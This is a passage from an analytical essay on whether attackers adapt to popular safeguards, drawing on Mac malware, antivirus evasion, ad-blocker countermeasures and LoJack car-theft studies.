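| Potentially unwanted applications | 35.2% | 15.1% | 4.8% |

Wardle (2026) writes in *The Mac Malware of 2025* that Mac malware is tracking the growth of the Mac's market share, which Moonlock puts at 60% over three years. Both have risen over the long run, but that is weak evidence of a link because many other things have risen too. They don't move together from year to year. A 60% rise over three years averages about 17% a year, yet the number of new malware families was flat between 2023 and 2024, while infostealers went from almost none of the attacks to more than a quarter.

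The arrival of malware that criminals can rent explains that jump better. Sophos' *Why AMOS matters* traces public reports of Atomic Stealer, or AMOS, which its developers rent out, back to at least April 2023. AMOS accounted for almost 40% of Sophos' Mac protection updates in 2025 and 78% of infostealers in Jamf's data. According to MacTech, renting an entry-level Mac stealer now costs $1,000 a month, down from $3,000. Wardle says the developer rents out the malware and separate teams spread it.

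This is roughly the market that Tikkanen said was missing in 2012. A seller of bypasses can cause this kind of abrupt jump even when the number of targets has barely changed. Developers may have entered the business because there were more Macs to attack, so both explanations could be partly right. But the 2024 jump probably marks the arrival of Atomic Stealer rather than an adoption threshold.

The vendors' numbers deserve some caution, partly because all these companies sell protection for Macs. Jamf's categories also overlap, since some stealers now install Trojan backdoors. Its separate breakdown by family gives Atomic Stealer only 4.1%, so Jamf must have counted differently there.

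### Defences that every Mac runs

So far this section has discussed the Mac's market share. Apple's built-in defences are better evidence about safeguards, because attackers have changed their methods to get past them.

Gatekeeper checks that Apple has approved an app before the app runs. In September 2024 Apple removed a well-known way around it that was simple enough for attackers to talk a victim through. According to Red Canary's *Mac malware*, attackers responded during 2025 by moving from apps to scripts and persuading users to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands. Gatekeeper doesn't check what users run in this way. Criminals were already using the same trick on Windows, so the bypass took little work to develop. It worked well on Macs partly because many users were used to installing legitimate software by pasting commands.

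Apple then extended XProtect, its built-in malware scanner, to check more scripts. The Eclectic Light Company's *How XProtect is hunting scripts* (2026) reports that the scripts in one current campaign change quickly to avoid detection, and that its developers also keep altering the main program, which they renamed from ".helper" to ".mainhelper". Center for Internet Security's *MacSync Stealer Campaign Impacting U.S. SLTT macOS Users* describes a larger redesign in February 2026, when the developers of another stealer replaced its program file with scripts that run in memory. Sophos researchers judged that this was a deliberate response to restrictions in macOS and security tools that had made the old method less effective.

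These are clear, dated cases of adaptation, but they can't show a threshold. Apple supplies Gatekeeper and XProtect with every Mac, so adoption is close to 100% throughout and there is no period of low adoption for comparison.

Flashback offers a small comparison of that kind. F-Secure's analysts found that one version looked for several security programs, including ClamXav and avast!, and deleted itself if it found any of them. An earlier version had disabled the part of XProtect that fetches updates. Flashback's developers thus avoided products that few Mac users had and attacked the one that came with the system. This fits the threshold model's prediction that when few machines are protected, attackers gain more by giving them up than by working to bypass each product. But the developers may have had another motive, since a Mac with security software might have sent a copy of Flashback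 to the vendor, which would have endangered all the other infections.

### Attackers who put off new work

The most detailed evidence on when attackers develop a new method comes from Windows. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, note that mass attackers use only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in the databases. They attribute this to the work of writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Developing an exploit takes much more work than reusing one, so an attacker does best to stay with the old one until enough victims have repaired the flaw.

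In a slightly simplified notation, the attacker should wait for a time

T* = (1/δ) · log[C/R − G · δ/(λ + δ)]

before introducing a new exploit. C is the exploit's cost and R the revenue from each infected machine, so C/R is the number of infections needed to pay for it. G is the number of machines that the new exploit would reach and the old one never could. The other two terms are the rate λ at which users repair flaws and the rate δ at which the attacker discounts future income.

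The attacker waits longer if a new exploit costs more, and less time if it exposes more new machines. If the attacker already has an exploit for one version of a program, a second exploit for that version reaches no new machines, so G is zero. Allodi and colleagues therefore expected to find only one widely used exploit per version.

In the model, a program's popularity makes the first exploit for it more valuable, because the exploit works on many machines. Popularity also delays the second exploit, because the first stays profitable while many machines remain unpatched.

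The researchers tested the model on records from Symantec's antivirus products on more than a million computers, covering up to three years for each. Each recorded attack had a signature, the pattern Symantec's software used to recognize it, and the researchers matched these signatures to the flaws exploited. They then paired successive attacks on the same machine and measured the days between them. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are about 2.3 million rows of such pairs. There were 1,573 different signatures, and the researchers dropped 112 because each covered several flaws.

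For about 800 days after a first attack, the next attack was more likely to exploit the same flaw than a new one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Attacks on two different flaws in the same version of a program were generally the rarest, though the pattern was unclear for server software.

Attackers used two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, an apparent exception to the rule. But the published exploits for the two were nearly identical, with the variables renamed and some of the code rearranged. The second had taken almost no effort to write, so the exception supports the idea that the effort required holds attackers back.

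The model's fit was modest, explaining about 13% of the variation in the number of attacked machines. With controls for the victim's location, type of machine and usual number of attacks, each additional year between attacks was associated with about 9% fewer attacked machines. Allodi and colleagues also could not tell attackers apart. They acknowledge that the delays could arise because only a few people have the skill to write exploits, but they doubt this because many sellers compete in criminal markets.

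The study's main gap on the question of adoption is that it did not measure software popularity, which it mentions only as a factor that may play a role. Its data also come entirely from Symantec's customers, so they can't show how a popular antivirus product compares with an obscure one. Symantec could record only the attacks that its software recognized. If new exploits escaped the software more often than old ones, the true delays are shorter than the measured ones.

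Allodi (2018) studied the supply side in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, after six months of activity in related forums gained him entry to a Russian criminal market. Sellers there offered exploits for Microsoft, Oracle and Adobe software, which between them ran on most computers. A standalone exploit package cost $2,973 on average. Renting an exploit kit, which bundles several exploits with the means of delivering them, cost an average of $694 for three weeks.

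New exploits for a given vendor's software typically appeared six months apart, a much shorter interval than the 800 days in the Symantec records. Attackers evidently keep using old exploits long after they could buy newer ones. An exploit that was twice as expensive had half the odds of having been seen in mass use by Symantec. This is consistent with cost deterring adaptation, although sellers may also charge more for exploits meant for only a few buyers. Allodi didn't include the software's market share in this analysis either.

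### Testing malware against antivirus products

Antivirus software is much easier for attackers to get around. In the work-averse model, the ongoing effort of disguising malware from scanners is small enough to ignore, because programs can do it automatically in minutes. If a bypass takes that little effort, the adaptation threshold for an ordinary antivirus product must be close to zero. Attackers have to do more work when a scanner looks at behaviour, since a new disguise doesn't change what the malware does. Allodi and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the model if detection could catch every variant of an attack.

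Criminal services have let malware authors test whether their disguised files evade antivirus products. The best documented is Scan4You, which ran from about 2009 until the arrest of its operators in 2017. Customers paid to upload a file and learn which of several dozen antivirus products detected it. Legitimate scanning sites pass suspicious files on to antivirus companies, but Scan4You promised not to. According to the US Department of Justice, one customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from an American retailer. A court sentenced one of the operators, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison in 2018.

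Such a service largely removes the protection a product might get from obscurity. Once an author has paid for a scan, checking the fortieth product costs no more than checking the first. Market share could still influence what the author does with the results. If 37 products miss the file and three detect it, the author will probably keep working on it if one of the three is popular, but may release it if all three are rare. Records of which files customers revised and which they released would show whether authors behave this way.

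No study seems to have separated the effect of an antivirus product's market share from the effect of its quality. Comparing detection rates would not be enough, because a vendor with more users sees new malware sooner and can therefore detect it better, as Geer and colleagues point out. A popular product may face more deliberate evasion and still have the higher detection rate. Market leaders may also spend more on security. Arce argues that leading platforms must do so to keep their share.

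A sudden change in one product's market share would help to show whether share drives evasion. The US government banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, for reasons unrelated to how well it detected malware. If share does drive evasion, malware aimed at Americans should have become easier for Kaspersky's products in other countries to catch since the ban. But Kaspersky also lost data from American computers, which would make that malware harder to catch, so the comparison would need to account for this loss.

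### The monoculture argument

A successful attack also does more damage when the product is widely used. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists made this case against Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity*. They argued that because nearly all personal computers ran Windows, a single flaw could expose nearly all of them, and each infected machine could attack the next with the same code. They wanted governments to encourage a mixture of operating systems.

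Critics replied that uniformity also has security benefits. Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, argued in 2009 that many attacks exploit mistakes in how people set up their machines. They argued that one carefully studied standard configuration can prevent more of these attacks than a mixture that nobody fully understands.

Diversity may also leave the average loss unchanged. Suppose that 1,000 computers run the same product, and that each year there is a 10% chance of an attack that disables every computer running it. The expected loss is 100 computers a year. If half switch to a second product with an independent 10% risk, the expected loss is still 100. The chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 10% to 19%. Diversity therefore helps a country that must keep some of its hospitals running,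 but hurts a company that can't operate without all its computers. These figures assume that attackers try equally hard whatever a product's share. If a smaller share makes a product less attractive to attack, diversity lowers the expected loss too.

Geer returned to the subject in the 2020 paper with Jardine and Leverett, which uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of all market shares, in percentage points. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500, the level above which economists usually consider a market very concentrated. On StatCounter's figures for August 2025, with Windows at 69.75% and Macs at 13.5%, desktop operating systems score a little over 5,000.

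The index can understate concentration when products share parts. Ten antivirus brands with equal shares would score 1,000, which looks healthy, but if all ten licensed the same detection engine, a bypass for one would work on all of them.

Geer and colleagues divide risk into the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage if it does. They argue that concentration draws attacks towards the largest targets and away from small ones. It has mixed effects on the chance of success, because large providers have better defences but face many more attempts. In their example, a small firm repels 75% of attacks and a large provider repels 99.9%. A firm that expects one attack would be safer moving to the provider unless the provider faced more than 287 attacks over the same period, because its chance of repelling all 287 is about 75% (0.999^287).

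This arithmetic assumes that each attack is independent of the others. In practice, an attacker who repeats a method that has already failed will usually fail again, so a provider can survive far more than 287 attempts. The US Department of Defense, another of their examples, receives 36 million suspicious emails a day. By the same formula, even if its filters stopped 99.9999% of them, it would be practically certain to be breached every day.

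Some of Geer and colleagues' evidence concerns the size of organizations rather than the popularity of software. They cite data on 300 firms in which large organizations took 47 days longer than small ones to repair half of their unexploited flaws, but large organizations may use either popular or obscure software. They also say that their cases are not systematic and that concentration need not always have these effects.

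### Shared attacks and shared accidents

Their two main examples of damage are different kinds of attack. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom, spread to about 200,000 devices in more than a hundred countries over a weekend. It relied on one Windows exploit, which the US National Security Agency had reportedly discovered and someone had since leaked. This is the classic danger of monoculture: an attacker can reuse one method everywhere. But WannaCry worked only on machines without Microsoft's latest security patches, so even computers with the same operating system did not all share the flaw.

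In 2016, attackers flooded Dyn with traffic. Dyn helped browsers find websites, and the attack disrupted about 69 other companies that relied on it, including Netflix and Spotify. Those companies did not need to share a flaw to be affected, so a mixture of operating systems would not have protected them.

A faulty update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sent the update to Falcon, its security product that runs deep inside Windows, and the computers that received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices went down, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

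The outage shows how much damage one widely shared component can do, and people often cite it as proof of the dangers of monoculture. It is not evidence about whether adversaries adapt to popular safeguards. A faulty update does the same harm to each machine however many others run the product, and nobody has to decide that the product is popular enough to be worth breaking.

The two dangers also call for conflicting precautions. A vendor can limit accidents by sending each update to a few customers first and checking for problems. But it needs to update everyone at once to stop an attack quickly, because attackers can keep profiting from a bypass until the last customer has the fix. After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would release this kind of update in stages. That makes another mass crash less likely, but the last customers to receive each update will wait longer for protection against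 new attacks.

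## How websites respond to ad blockers

Evasion of ad blockers is easier to study than evasion of antivirus software. Anyone can read an ad blocker's rules and load the websites they apply to, so a researcher can check every day whether a rule still works.

The adversary here is a publisher or advertiser who loses income when visitors block ads. The safeguard is usually a browser extension, such as Adblock Plus or uBlock Origin, that follows a filter list, a shared set of rules for what to block. The most popular list, EasyList, dates from 2005, and many ad blockers use it by default. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018), in *Who Filters the Filters*, counted 71,217 rules in it. Just under half stop the browser from fetching certain web addresses, 44% hide parts of a page, and the rest are exceptions that keep broad rules from blocking something useful.

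*The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways publishers respond to ad blockers. A publisher can disguise an ad, for example by moving it to an address that no blocking rule covers. Or it can detect the ad blocker and then ask the visitor to turn it off, or refuse to show the page.

Detecting an ad blocker takes very little work. A script puts bait on the page, such as an empty box named "banner_ads", waits a couple of seconds and checks whether the box is still there. *Detecting Anti Ad-blockers in the Wild* (Mughees, Qian and Shafiq) describes home-made detectors, most of which are five to ten lines long. Filter lists are public, so publishers can find out for free which bait will work before they use it. Scan4You's customers had to pay for that kind of information about antivirus products.

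Storey and colleagues expect ad blockers to have the advantage in the long run. The law requires ads to be recognizable to people, so software that looks at a page as a person does could find a disguised ad. Extensions also run with more privileges than a page's own scripts, which lets them hide from scripts that try to detect them.

### A popular list and an obscure one

*Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers*, by Drazner, Jonker and colleagues (2019), comes closest to testing whether popularity provokes evasion. In 2017 they downloaded the 5,000 most visited websites every day for 120 days and checked the copies against two filter lists, EasyList and Nano Defender. Nano Defender had far fewer users than EasyList and a different purpose, which was to defeat the scripts that detect ad blockers. They also followed the sites named in Nano Defender's rules for 140 days.

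They then calculated, for each day after a rule appeared, the fraction of rule-and-website pairs in which the rule still matched something on the page. For EasyList this fraction fell by about 0.13 percentage points a day, or roughly 10 points in 75 days, and then levelled off. With exception rules included, the loss was about 15 points. Nano Defender had no detectable loss. Drazner and colleagues concluded that websites were responding to EasyList but were not tracking updates to Nano Defender.

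The threshold inequality would predict this result, but so would several other explanations. People write filter rules to match a page as it is at the time. If the site later changes its layout or advertising supplier, a rule may stop matching even though nobody tried to evade it. Drazner and colleagues argued that this drift should have affected both lists, but conceded that it might affect Nano Defender less because its rules are much more specifically targeted. Detection scripts may also change less often than ads do.

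Drazner and colleagues also had too little data on Nano Defender rules older than about 45 days. At EasyList's rate of decline, a list would lose only about six points by that age, which could be hard to see in the noisier Nano Defender data. They report no direct test of whether the two rates differ, and finding a significant decline in one list but not the other doesn't establish that they do.

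The levelling off in EasyList's curve is also doubtful. EasyList gained a large batch of rules on day 45 of the crawl, so those rules have only 75 days of data, and the curve beyond 75 days comes from older rules. The researchers also left out any rule that never matched its site during the crawl. If a site had evaded an old rule before the crawl began, that rule would be missing, and the remaining old rules would look unusually durable.

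The same paper compares popular and obscure rules that serve the same purpose. EasyList has a section that targets detection scripts, and a companion list, the Adblock Warning Removal List, targets the messages those scripts display. The extension AdBlock turns on both lists by default. Together, these rules matched something on only three of the 5,000 sites, while Nano Defender's more obscure rules matched something on 666. Drazner and colleagues say that websites had clearly engineered around the more popular rules.

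This comparison controls for the rules' purpose but not for how well they were maintained. The popular rules had received few updates, while Nano Defender's developers were adding new ones. EasyList's policy is also to counter a detection script only if it limits what the site can do or seriously disrupts browsing. The lack of updates and this policy could explain much of the gap.

A better test would follow the same rules as their popularity changed. EasyList absorbed another list, Fanboy's List, in 2013. If popularity leads websites to evade rules, Fanboy's rules should have started to fail faster after the merger, and archived copies of websites might show whether they did. The effect might be small, though, because Fanboy's List was already popular.

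### Evasion by a minority of advertisers

Snyder and colleagues looked for evasion more directly and found no statistically significant reaction to EasyList among advertisers in general. For 74 days in 2018, they visited the 5,000 most popular websites and 5,000 drawn at random from the rest of the top million. They recorded what each page loaded and identified files by their content, so they could recognize a file that had moved to a new address.

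In general, blocked files did not change address more often after a new EasyList rule appeared than before, as they should have if advertisers were evading the list. The number of blocks from a new rule also did not generally rise at first and then fall, as it should have if advertisers were finding ways around the rule.

Some advertisers did appear to evade the rules. Snyder and colleagues counted four methods:

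| Method | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Moving a file to a different domain | 1,612 |
| Removing an image's dimensions from its address | 176 |
| Serving the file from the website's own domain | 84 |
| Removing words such as "ad" from the address | 73 |

A few advertisers accounted for many of the 1,612 domain changes. Moves from one of Google's advertising domains to google.com made up 499 of them. Another 185 were from cs03.etcodes.com to cs03.et-cod.com, and the added hyphen looks deliberate. Google may have had reasons other than avoiding ad blockers, since the researchers couldn't see why domains changed.

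The study could also have missed some evasion. An advertiser who altered a file slightly while moving it would have escaped notice, because the researchers identified files by their exact content. They blocked nothing during the visits and applied EasyList to the records afterwards, so they would have missed a site that switches to disguised ads only when it detects an ad blocker. Drazner and colleagues likewise matched rules against saved pages, so their data has the same gap.

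Still, the lack of a general reaction makes it more likely that much of EasyList's 10-point loss was ordinary drift. The long life of EasyList's crudest rules is further evidence against widespread evasion. One rule, added in September 2010, blocks certain kinds of content from addresses containing ".com/ads/". Any website owner could have read the rule and renamed the folder, yet eight years later it still matched 748,330 requests in the 74 days.

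In *Ad-blocking Games* (2012), Vratonjic, Manshaei and colleagues pointed out that removing words like "ad" from web addresses would defeat most ad blockers. They found that measures to deter ad blocking were absent from the market, even though simple ones would have cost little. At the time, Adblock Plus had about 14 million daily users on Firefox.

One possible reason is that a renamed folder wouldn't have worked for long. The median time between changes to EasyList was 1.12 hours, and volunteers added about 30 rules a day during the crawl. They don't fix every evasion that quickly, but a publisher who renames a folder must expect to do it again. Even an easy bypass can fail to be worth the effort if it lasts only a few days. Third parties also serve many of the ads, so the publisher who loses the income often doesn't control the ads' addresses.

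### How many sites detect ad blockers

Estimates of how many websites detect ad blockers range from 0.7% to over 30%, mostly because researchers have counted different things. *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking* (Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues, May 2016) gives the earliest of the main estimates. *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives the highest. It reports a sample of the top 10,000 sites, though Drazner and colleagues describe the sample as the top 5,000.

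| Study | Websites | What counts as detection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mughees and colleagues | Top 100,000 | A visible change to the home page | 0.7% |
| Nithyanand and colleagues | Top 5,000 | A script, shared by more than five sites, that checks for ad blockers | 6.7% |
| Drazner and colleagues | Top 5,000 | A match with any Nano Defender rule during the crawl | 13.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Top 10,000 | Code that runs differently when an ad blocker is on | 30.5% |

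Nithyanand and colleagues grouped similar scripts and read them by hand, so they missed disguised code and detectors that only a few sites used. Mughees and colleagues loaded each home page with and without Adblock Plus and trained a classifier to spot the differences. This method missed sites that detect an ad blocker but don't visibly respond.

Zhu and colleagues modified a browser to record which branch a page's code took at each decision point. They loaded every site three times with an ad blocker and three times without, to rule out differences due to chance. Comparing the recordings reveals even sites that detect ad blockers without visibly reacting. Of 1,000 detecting sites that they inspected by hand, only 66 reacted visibly.

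If those 1,000 were typical, about 2% of the top 10,000 sites reacted visibly. Nithyanand and colleagues found visible reactions on only six of the top 5,000, or about 0.1%. Visible reactions were rare in all three studies, and counting only these removes much of the apparent jump from 0.7% to 30.5%.

The 30.5% also overstates how many site owners chose to respond to ad blockers. On 2,219 of the 3,055 sites, all the detection code came from other companies. Google Analytics, which counts visitors, was the source on 614 sites, and YouTube on 311. An owner who embeds a video may not know that the player checks for ad blockers.

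Zhu and colleagues reported no false positives, but they tested for them on 100 sites without ads, where an ad blocker has nothing to change. On a site with ads, code might run differently just because an ad failed to load. The method also missed 13% of a set of sites known to react visibly, so its count of sites that respond to ad blockers could be too high or too low.

Many of the silent detectors report to the site owner or an advertising company how many visitors block ads. A publisher can therefore measure ad blocker adoption among its own visitors long before it decides to respond.

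### What a response costs

Acting against ad blockers costs websites more than detecting them, partly because it can drive visitors away. *To be Tough or Soft* (Zhao, Kalra and colleagues, 2020) measured this in a 2018 experiment on the Forbes website, which randomly divided 40,000 visitors who used ad blockers into two groups. One group had to turn off ad blocking for the page or site to read anything. The other saw "acceptable ads", which are fewer, plainer ads that the ad-blocking company had agreed to let through.

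The wall reduced page views per session by 19% and time spent by 23%, compared with acceptable ads. It had no significant effect on the most engaged readers, but casual visitors tended to leave. Visitors who turned off their ad blocker viewed more pages than those shown acceptable ads, probably because they were more interested to begin with.

Despite the 19% loss of page views, the wall would earn more per session if ordinary ads brought in at least 1.24 times as much per page as acceptable ads. If Forbes had to give up 30% of its income from acceptable ads, the wall would still earn more even if ordinary ads brought in 13% less per page than acceptable ads. But these figures are per session, and Zhao and colleagues found that visitors who faced the wall came back less often over time.

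Unlike the cost of developing a bypass, the losses from annoying visitors grow with the number of visitors who use ad blockers. If twice as many use them, an ad-block wall recovers roughly twice as much advertising income and drives away roughly twice as many people. A wall that loses money on the average ad-blocking visitor will therefore lose money however common ad blockers become.

Publishers can also pay an ad blocker's maker to let their ads through. *Ad Blocking, Whitelisting, and Advertiser Competition* describes the terms at Adblock Plus, which had 95% of the German market in 2017. A publisher that gains more than 10 million ad views a month this way pays 30% of the extra revenue, and smaller publishers pay nothing. About seventy companies, including Google and Microsoft, were clients in 2015, according to a Financial Times report cited by Calcalist.

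The option of a deal with the ad blocker raises the adaptation threshold. Suppose a large site loses $1 million a year to ad blocking, and either a bypass or a deal would recover all of it. The deal leaves the site with $700,000 after paying the ad blocker, so a bypass is better only if it costs less than $300,000 a year. Without the deal, a bypass would be worthwhile at any cost up to $1 million. The threshold is therefore more than three times as high when the deal is available. In practice the difference would be smaller, because acceptable ads probably earn less than ordinary ones and some users refuse them too.

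Other companies sell bypasses to publishers as "ad recovery". *Whitelisting versus Advertising-Recovery* (Singh, Sajeesh and Bhardwaj, 2024) reports that one of them, Blockthrough, takes 30% of the recovered revenue plus a fee that also rises with revenue. Publishers therefore pay little up front, so even a small site with few ad-blocking visitors could profit. But the bypass may not keep working. Drazner and colleagues found 67 sites using PageFair, a similar service, and Nano Defender filtered it on all of them.

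### Blocking share and the size of the site

Ad blocking has become more common since 2012, although estimates differ widely because some count people and others count devices or households. Storey and colleagues cite a study of Internet providers' data from 2012 to 2014, in which 10% to 18% of households had Adblock Plus on at least one device. PageFair estimated 2016 usage at 11% worldwide and 18% in North America. Singh and colleagues quote US figures that rise from about 16% of users in 2014 to about 27% in 2021.

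Publishers' responses to ad blockers became more common between 2012 and 2016. Vratonjic and colleagues found hardly any in 2012, and by 2016 several hundred popular sites had scripts to detect ad blockers. The increase is consistent with publishers reacting to wider use of ad blockers, but responding also became easier. In March 2016 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, released a detection script for its members. There is no comparable series of measurements after 2018.

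Mughees and colleagues tested Adblock Plus with its default setting, which lets acceptable ads through, and with a stricter setting that blocks them too. Of the top 100,000 sites, 556 reacted to the ad blocker with the default setting and 558 with the stricter one. The researchers believed few users chose the stricter setting, and suspected it was too rare to cost publishers much. They expected more sites to react if it spread. But an ordinary bait script reacts to both settings alike, so the result is weak evidence about whether publishers would make a special effort against the stricter one.

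Facebook was an early example of a large site responding alone. In August 2016 it announced that it would show ads on its desktop site to people using ad blockers. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020) explains that Facebook delivers ads and content from the same servers, so ad blockers can't tell them apart by address, and that it invests heavily in engineering to get round the blockers. Facebook credited these efforts for much of an 18% rise in desktop advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2016.

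Ad blockers responded with countermeasures, and the back-and-forth lasted for years. *WebGraph* (2021) cites a 2017 Ad Age article whose headline describes an ad blocker's "successful assault on Facebook" entering its second month, and a 2018 Adblock Plus post called "Ping pong with Facebook". A site as large as Facebook has the resources to keep replacing short-lived bypasses.

YouTube waited until June 2023 to begin testing a warning that viewers could watch only three videos unless they allowed ads or paid for a subscription. It extended the campaign worldwide that autumn. In 2024 it tested adding ads to the video stream on its own servers, which leaves ad blockers no separate address to block. It was still trying to stop ad blockers in 2025. YouTube took in about $29 billion from advertising in 2022, so recovering even 1% of that would be worth about $290 million a year.

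The share of users who block ads doesn't explain why YouTube acted against ad blockers when it did. If 25% of American users already blocked ads in 2021, a company of YouTube's size would have passed any plausible threshold for acting years before 2023. Its advertising revenue had fallen year on year for three quarters in a row, which may have prompted it to act. It also had a subscription to sell, so it could gain even from viewers who would never accept ads.

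Evidence on whether smaller sites respond less is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that higher-ranked sites were more likely to detect ad blockers, and Marketing Dive gives the figures as 38% of the top 1,000 and 30% of the top 10,000. But Nithyanand and colleagues found detection scripts on 6% of the top 1,000 sites and about 7% of the next 4,000. Mughees and colleagues found visible reactions spread evenly across the top 100,000. Larger sites may monitor ad blockers more closely but be no more willing to confront visitors who use them.

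A site's type of business may matter more than its rank in whether it detects ad blockers. In the study by Nithyanand and colleagues, general news sites made up 19.5% of the sites with detection scripts but only 9.4% of the top 5,000 sites. Online shops were less common among detecting sites than in the sample as a whole. A shop can still sell to visitors who block ads, while a free news site earns little from those visitors.

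In economic models of ad blocking, a website's response also depends on both ad revenue and the share of visitors who block ads, but none of the models gives a percentage that could serve as a general threshold. In the model by Singh and colleagues, two competing publishers choose between subscriptions alone, acceptable ads and ad recovery. Both choose ad recovery when advertising is lucrative and a relatively large share of visitors use ad blockers. They choose acceptable ads when advertising is less lucrative and enough visitors don't use ad blockers. They rely on subscriptions alone when advertising earns very little.

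Vratonjic and colleagues model a site that can treat each visitor separately. Such a site earns more by choosing ads or a fee for each visitor than by applying one policy to everyone. It needs enough ad-blocking visitors to cover the cost of detecting them, which they considered very low, but beyond that the share of visitors who block ads hardly matters.

Some publishers may do best not to respond. *The Beneficial Effects of Ad Blockers* describes how two competing sites can earn more by allowing ad blocking, because the people who most dislike ads block them and the sites can then show more ads to everyone else. This resembles displacement, since people without the safeguard bear more of the burden. Under these conditions, wider use of ad blockers does not necessarily lead sites to evade them.

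Size should be a better predictor than blocking share of which sites profit from evading ad blockers. The money at stake is roughly a site's advertising revenue multiplied by the share of visitors who block ads. Gordon and colleagues cite estimates of ad blocker use from 8% to 47%, a sixfold range, while advertising revenue can differ between sites by a factor of thousands. If evasion costs $1 million a year and recovers all the lost revenue, a site that would earn $10 million a year without ad blocking breaks even when 10% of its visitors block ads, while a site that would earn $10 billion breaks even at 0.01%.

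For a single site over time, the blocking share could matter more, because it can double in a few years while the site's revenue stays about the same. Testing this would require each site's own blocking share and the date the site first responded to ad blockers. The publishers and advertising companies that run the silent detectors already have much of that data.

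## What car theft, payment cards and two-step login show

Records of car theft and card fraud are better evidence than malware counts. Several safeguards reached some cities, car models or countries years before others, so researchers can compare those that had a safeguard with those that didn't yet. Owners and banks also report losses that the safeguard failed to prevent, whereas antivirus records can miss attacks that the software failed to stop.

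### A tracker that thieves couldn't see

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If someone steals the car, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied car theft as LoJack spread through the United States. LoJack started in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). According to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides, the study covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, so cities without LoJack could serve as a comparison. It also used data on each city's economy, police and age distribution. According to the same slides, only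 about 2% of all cars had LoJack five years after it entered an area, because it was installed in new cars.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. Theft also fell in the rest of the state, though by less, when it should have risen there if thieves had moved out of the city. Rates of other crimes barely changed. Thieves therefore responded mainly by stealing fewer cars, rather than by moving elsewhere or finding a way round the tracker.

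Such a small share could deter professional thieves because they steal so many cars. At 2% adoption, someone who steals one car has a 2% chance of picking one with LoJack, but someone who steals 100 has an 87% chance of picking at least one. Police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had LoJack. In Los Angeles, the signals helped them break up 53 workshops that stripped stolen cars for parts.

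The size of the fall is less certain. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, quotes Ayres and Levitt's estimate as a 60% reduction in theft at 2% coverage. One theft prevented for every three LoJacks implies a much smaller reduction. The cities with LoJack averaged 18 thefts a year per 1,000 residents. If they had one car for every two residents, 2% coverage would mean 10 LoJacks per 1,000 residents, which would prevent about 3.3 thefts, or 18%. Both figures could be right if the first few LoJacks in a city each prevented far more thefts than later ones, and Gonzalez-Navarro says Ayres and Levitt found rapidly diminishing returns.

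LoJack also tended to enter cities with a lot of car theft. The whole sample averaged only 12 thefts per 1,000 residents, and unusually high rates often fall on their own. Immobilizers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key, were spreading at the same time. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) reports that the share of new American cars with one rose from under 5% in 1989 to 86% two decades later. But immobilizers came with new cars whether or not a city had LoJack, so they can't easily explain a difference between cities with LoJack and cities without it.

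Adapting to LoJack would have been tedious for car thieves. The transmitter could be in any of about twenty places in a car, and at 2% adoption a thief would have had to search an average of 50 cars to find a transmitter.

### When thieves knew which cars had it

In Mexico, thieves could recognize the protected cars. Ford put LoJack trackers in certain new models at no extra charge, first in the state of Jalisco in 2001 and then in three more states in 2002. Its dealers advertised which models had them. Every new car of those models in those states had a working tracker for its first year.

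Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars with its own past. The states without LoJack couldn't serve as an ordinary control group, because thieves might have moved there.

| Group of cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Same models in other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
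| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%. Thefts of the same models rose by 52% in states without LoJack, and by 156% in the nearest of those states. The study measures displacement as the 22 extra thefts divided by the 119 prevented, or 18%. Gonzalez-Navarro explains that thieves wanted parts for particular models, so stealing the same model in the next state suited them better than stealing a different model on the same street.

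However, the 18% covers only one of the places thieves could have gone. For other models in the LoJack states, the 95% confidence interval for the change in thefts runs from a fall of about 760 to a rise of about 165. All 119 prevented thefts could have moved to those models without the study detecting it. An earlier version of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to unprotected cars in neighbouring states. There is good evidence that some thefts were displaced, but the number is uncertain.

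Displacement appeared while the safeguard was still rare. Before the programme, the models that later got LoJack made up only about 6% of recorded thefts in the four states.

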